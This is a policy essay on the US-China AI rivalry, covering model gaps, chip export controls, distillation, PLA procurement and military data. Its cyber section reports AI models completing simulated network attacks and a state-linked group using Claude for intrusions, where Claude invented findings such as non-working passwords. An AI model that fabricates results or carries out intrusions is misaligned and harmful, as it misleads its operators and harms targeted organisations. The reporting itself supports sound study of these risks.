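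Kimi K3 beat even those two American models on Arena's test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed well below the best American models in cyber tests. The gap may have been weeks for some kinds of work and months for others. The gap is also smallest on the day a Chinese model is released, and grows with each new American model.

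| Comparison | Date of the data | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open-weight and closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, Chinese and American models | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Stanford HAI, votes on Arena | March 2026 | 39 points, or roughly 5 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | about 6 months |

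For military purposes, the longer estimates of the American lead deserve more weight. An armed force will give a model problems that are not on any public test, such as its own maps, message formats and equipment faults, and Chinese models have done worst on unfamiliar problems. Six to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the lead in the first half of 2026. Kimi K3 is a reason to think the lead has since shrunk, at least in software work.

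### What unreleased models hide

All these comparisons cover models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models for safety, business or competitive reasons, as Anthropic did by restricting the release of Mythos, so the real gap may be larger than the measured one. Such a model gives American forces a larger lead than the public figures show, but only once they are using it.

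Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but they have less obvious reason to hold them back because they compete by giving their models away. Moonshot, for example, planned to publish Kimi K3's parameters within eleven days of launching it. The Chinese government could also have a secret model, but there is no public sign of one. McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that, as far as they know, commercial laboratories rather than the government build China's most capable models. They work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and have read thousands of the PLA's AI procurement documents, so they would be more likely than most to notice a secret government model.

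### Chips, money and electricity

The American lead in compute is much larger than the lead in models. In his Modern War Institute article, Dotterrer says the United States has more than 4,000 data centres and China about 400, and that the biggest American cloud companies spend five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. The spending ratio is more informative, because a count of data centres treats a small server hall and a giant AI campus alike. The ratio for private investment in AI is larger still, 23 to 1 by Stanford's figures as reported in The Next Web (2026), but Stanford cautions that the data probably understate Chinese spending. Much of China's investment comes from the state, so a count of private deals leaves it out.

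The American strength in chips is design. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is American, but it has most of its advanced chips made in Taiwan. China's best-known alternative comes from Huawei, the telecommunications company. Z.ai reportedly trains language models on Huawei chips, and McFaul and Bresnick note that DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to use more Chinese chips for inference, or running models after training. Inference is the easier place to start because a company can divide it among many modest chips, while training a large model requires thousands of chips to work closely together for weeks.

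China has the advantage in electricity. According to Dotterrer, it has more than twice the generating capacity of the United States and is adding capacity fifteen times faster. Stanford HAI reports that AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts in 2025, roughly what New York State uses at its peak. National totals do not show how much power is available at a particular site, and most of China's new capacity will go to factories, homes and vehicles. Still, an American company may have chips waiting for a grid connection, while a Chinese company may have power but too few good chips. A company with plentiful electricity can partly make up for poor chips by running more of them and accepting the higher power bill.

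Chinese models are closer to American ones in performance than their training compute alone would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 66 trillion trillion calculations to train GPT-5, while Moonshot used about 5.8 trillion trillion, one-eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5. Moonshot released its model less than six months after GPT-5 and came within two index points of it. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, but the difference in compute would still be large if that figure were off by a factor of two.

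Better methods account for some of the elevenfold difference. Dotterrer says that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. Over half a year, that would cut the requirement by a factor of about 1.7, which leaves most of the difference unexplained. Tuning to public tests may explain another part. A follower also wastes less compute on failed experiments, because the leader's products show which abilities are achievable.

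### Distillation

Distillation is another way to save compute, and the one American officials complain about most. A company sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, often through ordinary paid accounts, and trains its own model on the answers. Those answers contain good solutions that would take a lot of compute to find from scratch, and also the intermediate reasoning if the stronger model's owner lets users see it. Export controls on chips do not prevent this, because a Chinese company can query an American model without owning the computers that run it.

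McFaul and Bresnick write that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories reportedly distilled from American models. Bessent takes this to mean that Chinese companies can never overtake American ones. Distillation alone would keep them behind, because they can only copy models they have access to. American companies can therefore protect a new ability for a time by not selling it to the public, though they lose the revenue. But a Chinese company that distils from several American models and adds its own research could get ahead in some areas, and DeepSeek's R1 contained original work.

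### From the first export controls to the H200

The United States first restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rules covered Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers, but the US government restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed an even weaker chip, the H20. The government blocked the H20 in April 2025 but reversed that decision in the summer.

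In December 2025 the Trump administration went much further and let companies seek licences to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is an improved H100, one generation older than Blackwell. Blackwell, Nvidia's newest line at the time, stayed off limits. Dotterrer notes that when the policy changed, 18 of the world's 20 largest clusters of AI chips still ran mainly on chips of the H200's generation. He concludes that the decision significantly erodes the advantage the controls were meant to protect.

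How much the American lead erodes depends on how many chips reach China, and opening a licence route is not evidence of large deliveries in 2026. A licence allows Nvidia to sell, but McFaul and Bresnick report that Beijing has issued guidance to limit Chinese laboratories' use of foreign chips because it wants them to depend on Chinese suppliers. American policy was also unsettled. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a package of bills to tighten the restrictions, while press reports suggested that the White House might bargain over compute at the May summit between Trump and Xi.

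China's government is in effect accepting a chip shortage now to build a domestic chip industry. American supporters of the H200 licences expect sales to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. Both governments' policies make sense mainly if the rivalry will last for many years. If they expected the decisive AI system within two or three years, China should want the best chips immediately and the United States should refuse to sell it any.

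### How American compute reaches the PLA

In April 2026, in time for the committee's debate, McFaul and Bresnick published a review of three years of PLA procurement documents. It describes two routes from American chips to Chinese forces.

In the first route, a Chinese company such as DeepSeek trains a model on American-designed chips, and a PLA unit then buys a system that includes the model. In August 2025, for example, one unit asked for a system built on a DeepSeek model that could translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. In two other documents, the PLA sought a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles and a DeepSeek model to use in propaganda and "psychological attack". It also sought DeepSeek for cyber training.

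The second route is to buy the chips themselves, which was the more common kind of request for American compute in the documents. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, which US rules bar from sale to China. It wanted to model how objects appear to radar, other electromagnetic sensors and infrared cameras, with help from two language models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. Such research can help a military recognize an enemy aircraft or hide its own. A July 2025 request specified a server with H20 chips. A July 2024 request sought 10 million hours of processor time from a supercomputer supplier that could also provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips, so the unit would not have had to own the restricted hardware. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026.

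In its May 2025 request, the laboratory was probably asking to use American chips to run an American model that a Chinese company had improved. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model of early 2025 was a version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, that DeepSeek had retrained on answers from R1.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said by contrast that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips for security reasons, and that China does not need them to build its military. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he may be right about weapons. A military would be unwise to put a chip in a missile if its enemy could cut off the supply or might have tampered with it, and many of the PLA documents require domestic technology. His argument may not hold for laboratories, however. The one with the sixteen H100s wanted them for research, where losing the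 supply would be an inconvenience.

McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge limits in the documents, which do not show how many American chips the PLA uses. A request is also weaker evidence than a delivery, and the PLA presumably keeps its most sensitive purchases out of public notices. Sixteen H100s fill about two servers, far too few to train a frontier model. The notices establish that PLA units want American chips and are trying out models trained on them, but not that the PLA depends on the chips or the models.

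McFaul and Bresnick argue that tighter controls would hamper the PLA, because whatever slows China's commercial laboratories also slows development of the models the PLA can buy. The argument is sound for future models but does not apply to existing ones, since anyone can copy an open-weight model to a thousand military computers without new training. A control that delayed the next Chinese model by six months would also make little difference to a unit that mainly needs translation and document search.

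Chip controls may limit how widely the PLA can deploy AI more than they limit the quality of its models. Each query takes some compute, so a military that wants AI for hundreds of thousands of staff and for continuous searches of imagery needs many chips for inference. A shortage would force the PLA to choose which units get the service, or to compete with Chinese businesses for the same capacity. However, Chinese-made chips are closer to being good enough for inference than for other AI work, which weakens the effect of the controls.

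### Where the researchers train and work

The share of top AI researchers working at American institutions fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. Dotterrer takes these figures from the Global AI Talent Tracker of MacroPolo, an American think tank. Qiu, however, puts the American share at about 59% in 2024. Together, these figures would mean that the American share fell by 17 percentage points in three years and recovered fully in the next two.

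More likely, the two figures count different people. MacroPolo's main figures cover researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, and it treats this group as roughly the top fifth of the field. It also tracks a much smaller elite, in which the American share is higher. A figure of 59% for 2024 would fit a select group like that. In the broader group, it would mean that the United States had regained 17 points in two years, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in arrivals. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has dropped by 89% since 2017, according to The Next Web's summary of the Stanford report, although most of those who came earlier may well still be there.

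Both numbers can therefore be right. The United States still employs most of the very best researchers, but no longer employs most of the larger group of excellent ones. The very best may matter more for inventing a new kind of model, but the larger group matters more for adapting models to thousands of uses, which Ding expects to decide the outcome. A count of conference authors cannot test his claim that the United States trains AI engineers better, since many good engineers never publish.

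Secrecy may also distort the trend. American companies publish less about their best models than they once did, and a researcher who leaves a university for secret work at one of them can drop out of a count based on papers. This could explain part of the American decline since 2019. Another count, cited by ThePrint (2026), finds 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, far more than in second-placed India, but it covers only researchers outside China and so cannot be used to compare the United States with China.

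DeepSeek's R1 paper is better evidence of what China can do with its own people. Nearly all of its roughly 200 authors had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied nowhere else, according to an analysis that Dotterrer cites. Foreign universities helped train the rest, but the team still came close to the best American models of the time. Tighter American visa rules would not have prevented that, and might have sent more researchers home.

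This also weakens the obstacle to catching up that the Gillis describe. Chinese laboratories now have hundreds of people who have trained large models, so the laboratories have acquired much of the tacit knowledge without stealing it. But neither country's armed forces automatically benefit from this expertise, because commercial laboratories can usually pay such people far more.

### What a ship or a drone can run

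Most of the American lead is in models that run in large data centres. A ship under radio silence or a drone under heavy jamming cannot rely on reaching one, so it has to run its models on board, which engineers call inference at the edge. Dotterrer warns that a model that excels in a data centre is useless to forces in the field if it cannot run on their hardware.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less. A warship has the space and electricity for many such cards, so its crew could in principle use a model about as good as the world's best a year before. The Chinese navy could do the same with models that anyone can download. A six-month lead at the frontier would then largely disappear, and the work of installing models would matter more.

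Neither GPT-5.5 nor Kimi K3 would fit on a small battery-powered drone, which cannot spare the several hundred watts that a powerful graphics card can draw. Such a drone is more likely to carry a narrow model that recognizes vehicles or follows a target after the operator loses contact. The quality of that model depends mainly on having the right training pictures, taken in the right weather and through the right camera, and on a chip that is light, cheap and available in very large numbers.

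Even some of the PLA's laboratory work does not need frontier models. The two models in the request for sixteen H100s had 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, forty times as many as the larger of the two.

A lead in frontier models can still help indirectly with AI that runs on small chips. A company can distil its best model into a small one, or use the best model to write a drone's software and label its training pictures. An American company can do this with a model it has not released, while Chinese companies can use only the models they have built or can get access to.

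## Cyber operations, where a lead of months may count

A better model can become a military capability faster in cyber operations than anywhere else. Nobody has to build a factory or refit a ship, and a small team with access to the model can start searching software for flaws the same day. If both countries need only a few weeks to field a new model, a six-month lead in the laboratory gives a lead of nearly six months in the field.

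The most valuable software flaws are zero-days, so called because the maker doesn't know about them and has had no days to fix them. Whoever finds one first can report it to the maker, whose repair (a patch) then protects everyone who installs it, including the rival, since American and Chinese offices use many of the same programs. The finder can instead keep the flaw secret and use it to break in, but that leaves their own side's computers exposed to the next person who finds it.

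### What the models can do

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has run the most informative public tests. It built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to gain full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it gave Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, ten attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack three times, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

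AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, on a network with industrial control systems, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month as Mythos Preview, completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, so a second American company matched Anthropic's first result almost immediately.

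AISI also measures the length of cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, based on how long an expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the two April models then exceeded that trend. At the February rate, a model six months ahead can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. The figure is rough, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and experts estimated many of the task lengths without doing the tasks.

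The simulated networks are easier targets than real ones. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" cyber level of its safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given a general goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that some answers had been in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously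 unreported flaws. In trials led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

This is stronger evidence than a simulated network with no defenders, but OpenAI ran the assessment itself, and a protected program is different from a network with a security team watching it. OpenAI has given only a small group of testers the model's advanced cyber functions, and plans to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards on the general version may also stop legitimate work.

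### How far behind Chinese models are in cyber work

In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag by matching each open model to an earlier closed model with similar performance and comparing their release dates. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier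 even when new, so the gap on long attacks may be more than seven months.

AISI also cautions that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, though Kimi K3 provides some evidence about the timing.

| Model on The Last Ones | Average steps, of 32 | Full completions, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 |
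| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models when Kimi K3 came out | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

Kimi K3's average performance was about level with that of a five-month-old American model. Its only completion came a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. UK AISI and CAISI found a wider gap on ExploitBench. The best American models ran their own code on the target, the most serious result, for an average of 20 of 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

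Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so anyone with enough hardware can now run the model without Moonshot seeing how they use it. The model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks in the tests. Open models can also be far cheaper. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full-length run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who has many targets and doesn't mind failing at most of them may prefer the cheapest model to the best one.

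### The NSA and Mythos

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, was using Mythos Preview within twelve days of its announcement on 7 April, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). That is a very short delay, particularly as the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was trying to cut Anthropic off in a contract dispute. The whole agency may not have been using the model, and the sources did not know what the NSA was doing with it. Most of the roughly 40 organisations with access were searching their own systems for flaws.

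Some of the NSA's work was certainly defensive in this way. In June, Senator Mark Warner, citing the agency's director, said that Mythos had got into nearly all American classified systems within hours. A US official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) explains that the work was part of a red-teaming effort, in which authorised testers attack their own side's networks to find weak points. The official's account does not settle how many of those systems were vulnerable.

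The evidence of offensive use is weaker. The Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt it. One person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in China and Iran. But according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, it was unclear whether the NSA had used the model in a live operation, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny the report.

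Hardware shortages can delay the fielding of even software. The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and other companies on their classified networks. Mythos runs on older chips, which reportedly made it the only quick solution, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*.

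Policy can also take a capability away. In June the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5, though one of Defense One's sources thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. Mythos was the best cyber model in the world, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyber defense agency, which helps protect American banks and power plants, had no access to it in April, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

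### AI in Chinese operations

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 companies and government agencies. The company concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work while people approved the main decisions. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025). Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work, according to TAG24's *Tech giant Anthropic reveals Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks*. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the attribution "unfounded speculation", and no independent agency had confirmed it when Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous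 cyberattack targeting global organizations* appeared.

If Anthropic is right, the Chinese side was using the American lead in AI to attack American and other targets. It lost access to Anthropic's model when the company closed the accounts. The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off someone running a downloaded copy in this way.

Thirteen months later, a group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China was working mostly with DeepSeek. It used ARTEX, a program in which several AI agents divide up an intrusion and a person steps in at decision points. Starting on 17 October 2026, the group went after more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries and American defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got into nine of them, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).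 That is a low success rate for a skilled team but a lot of break-ins for a small team in 11 days, and CrowdStrike may not have seen them all.

In December the New York Times reported that US officials suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX, an AI-powered tool, to breach several American agencies, including networks used by the CIA and the FBI. China denied it, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The CIA system was unclassified, and an FBI alert about ARTEX in November did not mention these breaches or blame China, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. A Chinese engineer had released ARTEX that summer to help organisations defend themselves. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that it breaks in by trying known, unpatched flaws on a great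 many targets.

None of this required the world's best model. Tom Kellermann of the security company TrendAI says that China's advantage "lies less in the AI itself" than in the scale and coordination of its hacking groups, which share tools and even access to networks. He was interviewed for Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*, which also warns that outsiders know little about the models Chinese groups run privately. The Chinese security company 360 claims to have built an equivalent of Mythos. A better Chinese model may be in use where Western companies cannot observe it.

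### How the lead wears away

The leader can no longer exploit a flaw once it has been patched. By early June 2026, organisations with access to Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations. Each repair also removes a possible way into Chinese networks that run the same software, so the NSA loses some offensive opportunities whenever American companies use the same model for defence.

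A patch protects only those who install it, and publicity about a flaw helps attackers as well as defenders. CrowdStrike (2026) reported from its own customers' data that China-linked groups exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*, the company's researchers think frontier models are probably adding to the number of published flaws while defenders have less time to fix each one. An organisation that is slow to patch could therefore end up less safe because American models found more flaws.

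The rival can also copy the model. Anthropic says three Chinese laboratories sent Claude millions of queries through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that the weak cyber results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit that accusation. The results may be weak because American companies block advanced cyber answers, so a copier has fewer to learn from. If so, restricting access protects the lead in cyber better than the lead in general ability, though the evidence so far is one model's scores.

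Restricting access to a model does not stop hackers from stealing its parameters, and a successful theft could immediately end a six-month lead. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing security reviews, reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remained vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that the reviewers, from the RAND Corporation, had no access to its systems.

### What half a year could achieve

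The safest use of a six-month lead is defence. AISI calls the gap "preparation time", in which defenders with the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers can get equally capable models without safeguards. The 10,000 flaws took about two months to find, so six months is long enough to find many flaws. It is much less likely to be long enough to repair them all, because hospitals, power companies and armed forces run old equipment that they cannot easily update. CISA, which would have to push them to make the repairs, has lost many of its staff.

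On offence, a six-month lead could let a country enter networks that its rival cannot yet protect and stay there after the rival's models have caught up. Many experts believe that Chinese groups are already hiding in American, Japanese and Taiwanese infrastructure so they can disrupt services if a war starts. Such access could delay an enemy's reinforcements or confuse its logistics in the first days of fighting. But the attacker can never be sure that the access still works, because a routine update may have closed it and checking too often risks discovery.

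A six-month lead would not keep Chinese groups out of American networks, because they are getting in by using older models to exploit old flaws. There is also no public evidence that such a lead would let either country shut down the other's command networks or nuclear forces. Nobody has published a test in which a model defeated a large, actively defended military network. In peacetime, the leader would mostly gain intelligence, which is valuable, but both countries already spy on each other without going to war.

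A six-month lead could matter more if American companies keep it for several years. American agencies would then keep getting models that find flaws the current Chinese models miss, even as both sides repair the older flaws. But the agencies would need prompt access to each new model, and in June 2026 parts of the NSA lost access to the newest one because of a decision by their own government.

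## China's application settings and data

Hackers can use a new model with little more than computers and a network connection. Most other military uses of AI, such as landing a drone or telling a destroyer from a tanker, involve physical objects, and models learn these tasks from examples. People who expect China to do well despite its weaker models often point to its supply of data. China has 1.4 billion people, the world's largest manufacturing base and a government that collects a great deal of data. The computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee compared China's data to Saudi Arabia's oil.

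China's application settings provide engineers and cheap components that its armed forces can use, but most of the data from these settings does not apply to combat.

### From the factory to the armed forces

In *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Diane Staheli (2026) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, told a commission that advises Congress on China how industrial use of AI produces data that improves it. Staheli says the cycle starts with cheap open models that factories, warehouses and robot makers can afford to install. The machines then record sensor readings, control signals and errors. Many of these records are already labelled by outcome, such as whether a robot picked up a part or dropped it. Engineers use the records to train a better model, more companies install it, and the cycle repeats. Staheli expects the models to become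 more reliable and better at handling rare events, which matters to armies as well as factories.

A factory in Guangdong used video from its 5G cameras to improve quality inspection, which cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the same commission. This kind of inspection needs only a small model running on modest hardware beside the production line, so American chip controls hardly affect it.

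The PLA can draw on this activity for data, people and parts. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul explain in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) that China's state defence conglomerates have struggled to develop AI themselves, so the PLA increasingly turns to commercial companies. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US* cites a CSET count of 1,560 organisations that won at least one PLA AI contract in 2023 and 2024.

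People and parts move fairly easily from civilian to military work. An engineer who has made a vision model run on a cheap chip in a dusty factory has learned something useful for drones. Parts made in large numbers for civilian products get cheaper for military buyers too. Chinese companies supply an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026).

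Data is harder to pass on. Qiu points out that a company running an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't have to share its data with the developer. The Guangdong factory can therefore improve its own inspections without helping other factories. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in People's Daily in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered" and had become a leading bottleneck for Chinese models. Luong adds that Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data between the big apps and other developers, and that censors keep deleting Chinese web pages.

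Staheli thinks the state can overcome much of this because it can compel companies and research institutes to pool their data. In the United States, she says, organisations may hold more or better data in total but guard it as property. Even if the Chinese state orders companies to hand over their files, someone still has to reconcile the formats and labels used by thousands of factories. Beijing has also let companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets, which gives them a reason to organise it but also to charge for it.

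### How much AI each economy uses

China installs more industrial robots than any other country, as Policy Circle's *China’s AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* notes. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new robots in Chinese factories in 2024, almost nine times the roughly 34,000 in American factories. However, many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use no AI, so the count is better evidence of how many places China could install AI than of how much AI it has installed.

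The two countries are closer in driverless taxis. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Waymo, its American competitor, had reported the same number of paid rides that April.

According to Shen Jianguang, more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers use AI. This figure is not comparable with results from American surveys, which usually also cover small firms and services. "Using AI" can also mean anything from using one office chatbot to running an automated production line.

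China clearly has the larger industrial base in which to apply AI, but the United States also has many application settings. Qiu credits China with the advantage in using AI, yet lists Apple, Meta and Tesla among America's strengths because they have so many users and devices.

### Four tests for military data

*Messier than Oil*, a 2020 CSET study, concluded that which country produces more raw data is a poor predictor of which will build better military AI. The country that first has suitable data stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training has the advantage in a particular application.

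The argument amounts to four tests for data. The data must be relevant to the task, showing the right objects through the right sensor. It must be labelled so the model can learn what each example shows. It must be accessible to the people building the system. And it must represent battle conditions, including weather, damage and enemy deception. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the study, gives the example of a self-driving tank on ground full of shell holes, where traffic data from civilian cars would not help.

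Suppose the PLA wants to find an American destroyer by radar and has millions of pictures from street cameras. The pictures are accessible, since the state runs many of the cameras, but they fail the other three tests. They show people and cars in visible light from a few metres away. An imaging radar on a satellite sends out microwave pulses and builds a picture from the echoes. Metal corners on a ship appear as bright points, surfaces that face away from the radar may disappear, and a ship that rolls during the measurement looks smeared. The radar picture has no colour and few of the textures that a model learns from street scenes. Street-camera labels such as "pedestrian" also don't help a model recognise ships.

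China's street cameras are even less useful for finding submarines, because a sonar model has to be trained on underwater recordings of pumps and propellers against the noise of waves, animals and merchant ships. Temperature and salt content bend sound, so the same submarine sounds different in another sea or season. The recordings are also hard to label, because someone has to know which submarine was there, and crews try hard to hide that.

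Chinese military researchers have to collect ship data deliberately, and in small amounts. In January 2026 a team led partly by the Naval Aeronautical University in Yantai published a data set of just over 2,000 pairs of ship images, one visible-light and one infrared, with nearly 20,000 labelled objects. The Star's *China opens world's largest ship data set* (2026) reports that an older infrared-only set has 22,364 objects, so the new set is novel more for its paired images than for its size. The team took all the pictures in coastal waters off Yantai, where American warships are rare, and has not yet released the radar images it plans to add.

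Satellite images are more plentiful. The Chinese Academy of Sciences built a database of 15,000 high-definition images with 1 million labels, detailed enough to teach a model to identify types of aircraft, according to Chen's *China makes ‘world’s largest satellite image database’ to train AI better*. But China got this data by launching observation satellites and labelling the images, which any country with satellites and money can do.

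### Where civilian data does help

CSET's 2020 finding of little ability to transfer commercial data and models to military work is outdated. Developers now train a general model on an enormous amount of data and then adapt it to a particular job with far less, as Goldman and Grossman (2026) describe in *From Data to Victory*, published in the Pentagon's Joint Force Quarterly. A commercial model can therefore help an American corps write an operations order, or a DeepSeek model can translate for a PLA unit.

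This kind of transfer doesn't especially favour China, because much of the text comes from the public web, which both countries can access. Staheli warns that an adversary could plant misleading pages there, and that these could end up in the training data of several American models at once because their developers draw on the same few collections.

Chinese civilian data gives the clearest advantage in surveillance, because cameras at military bases record the same kinds of images of faces and cars as cameras on city streets. The PLA has asked companies for systems that recognize people by their faces and the way they walk. Staheli also lists crowd analysis and vehicle and drone tracking among the areas where weaker privacy rules help Chinese developers. Such systems could help the PLA protect its bases or control an occupied city, but they would be much less useful in a naval battle.

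The ratings below are rough judgements of how far civilian data helps with each task, in either country.

| Military task | Help from civilian data | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing people and tracking cars | Large | Same cameras and same targets |
| Translation and paperwork | Large | Most of the language is ordinary |
| Supply and maintenance | Moderate | Warehouses and engines are similar, but civilian routes are not under attack |
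| Drone navigation | Moderate | Trees and buildings are similar, but civilian drones rarely face deliberate jamming |
| Recognizing tanks in photographs | Small | A general image model learns faster but still needs pictures of tanks |
| Recognizing a warship by radar | Very small | Different sensor and different target |
| Recognizing a submarine by sound | Almost none | Useful recordings are rare and secret |

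The PLA's requests suggest that the tasks at the bottom of the table matter most to it. Probasco and colleagues reviewed more than 9,000 of its AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and found many for technology to detect American vessels on and under the sea. China's factories and street cameras are least useful for these tasks.

### Data that China gathers on purpose

China can collect militarily useful data without fighting. A Reuters investigation carried by Defense News tracked Chinese research ships across the Pacific, Indian and Arctic oceans. At least eight had mapped the seabed and another ten had carried mapping equipment, including in waters near the Philippines, Guam and Hawaii. Peter Scott, a former head of Australia's submarine force, called the data "potentially invaluable" to Chinese submarines preparing for war. The data passes the tests of relevance and representativeness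 because the ships collect it where submarines would fight.

Gregory Falco, an aerospace engineer at Cornell University, worries more about data that nobody considers sensitive. His main example in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Falco, 2026) is a drone's routine log, which records its position, movement and power use. High power use with little movement suggests that the drone is watching a site, while bursts of movement suggest that it is chasing something. Some drones send their logs to the manufacturer, and Falco argues that anyone who gathers enough of these logs could work out when American forces are testing a new system or preparing to use it.

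He describes similar data collection in space, where Chinese satellites briefly approach American ones, letting China see how quickly the Americans notice and how they respond. The satellite operator's reaction serves as the label for the data. Drone logs are harder to use because someone must know what several drones were doing before a model can learn to recognize the same mission elsewhere.

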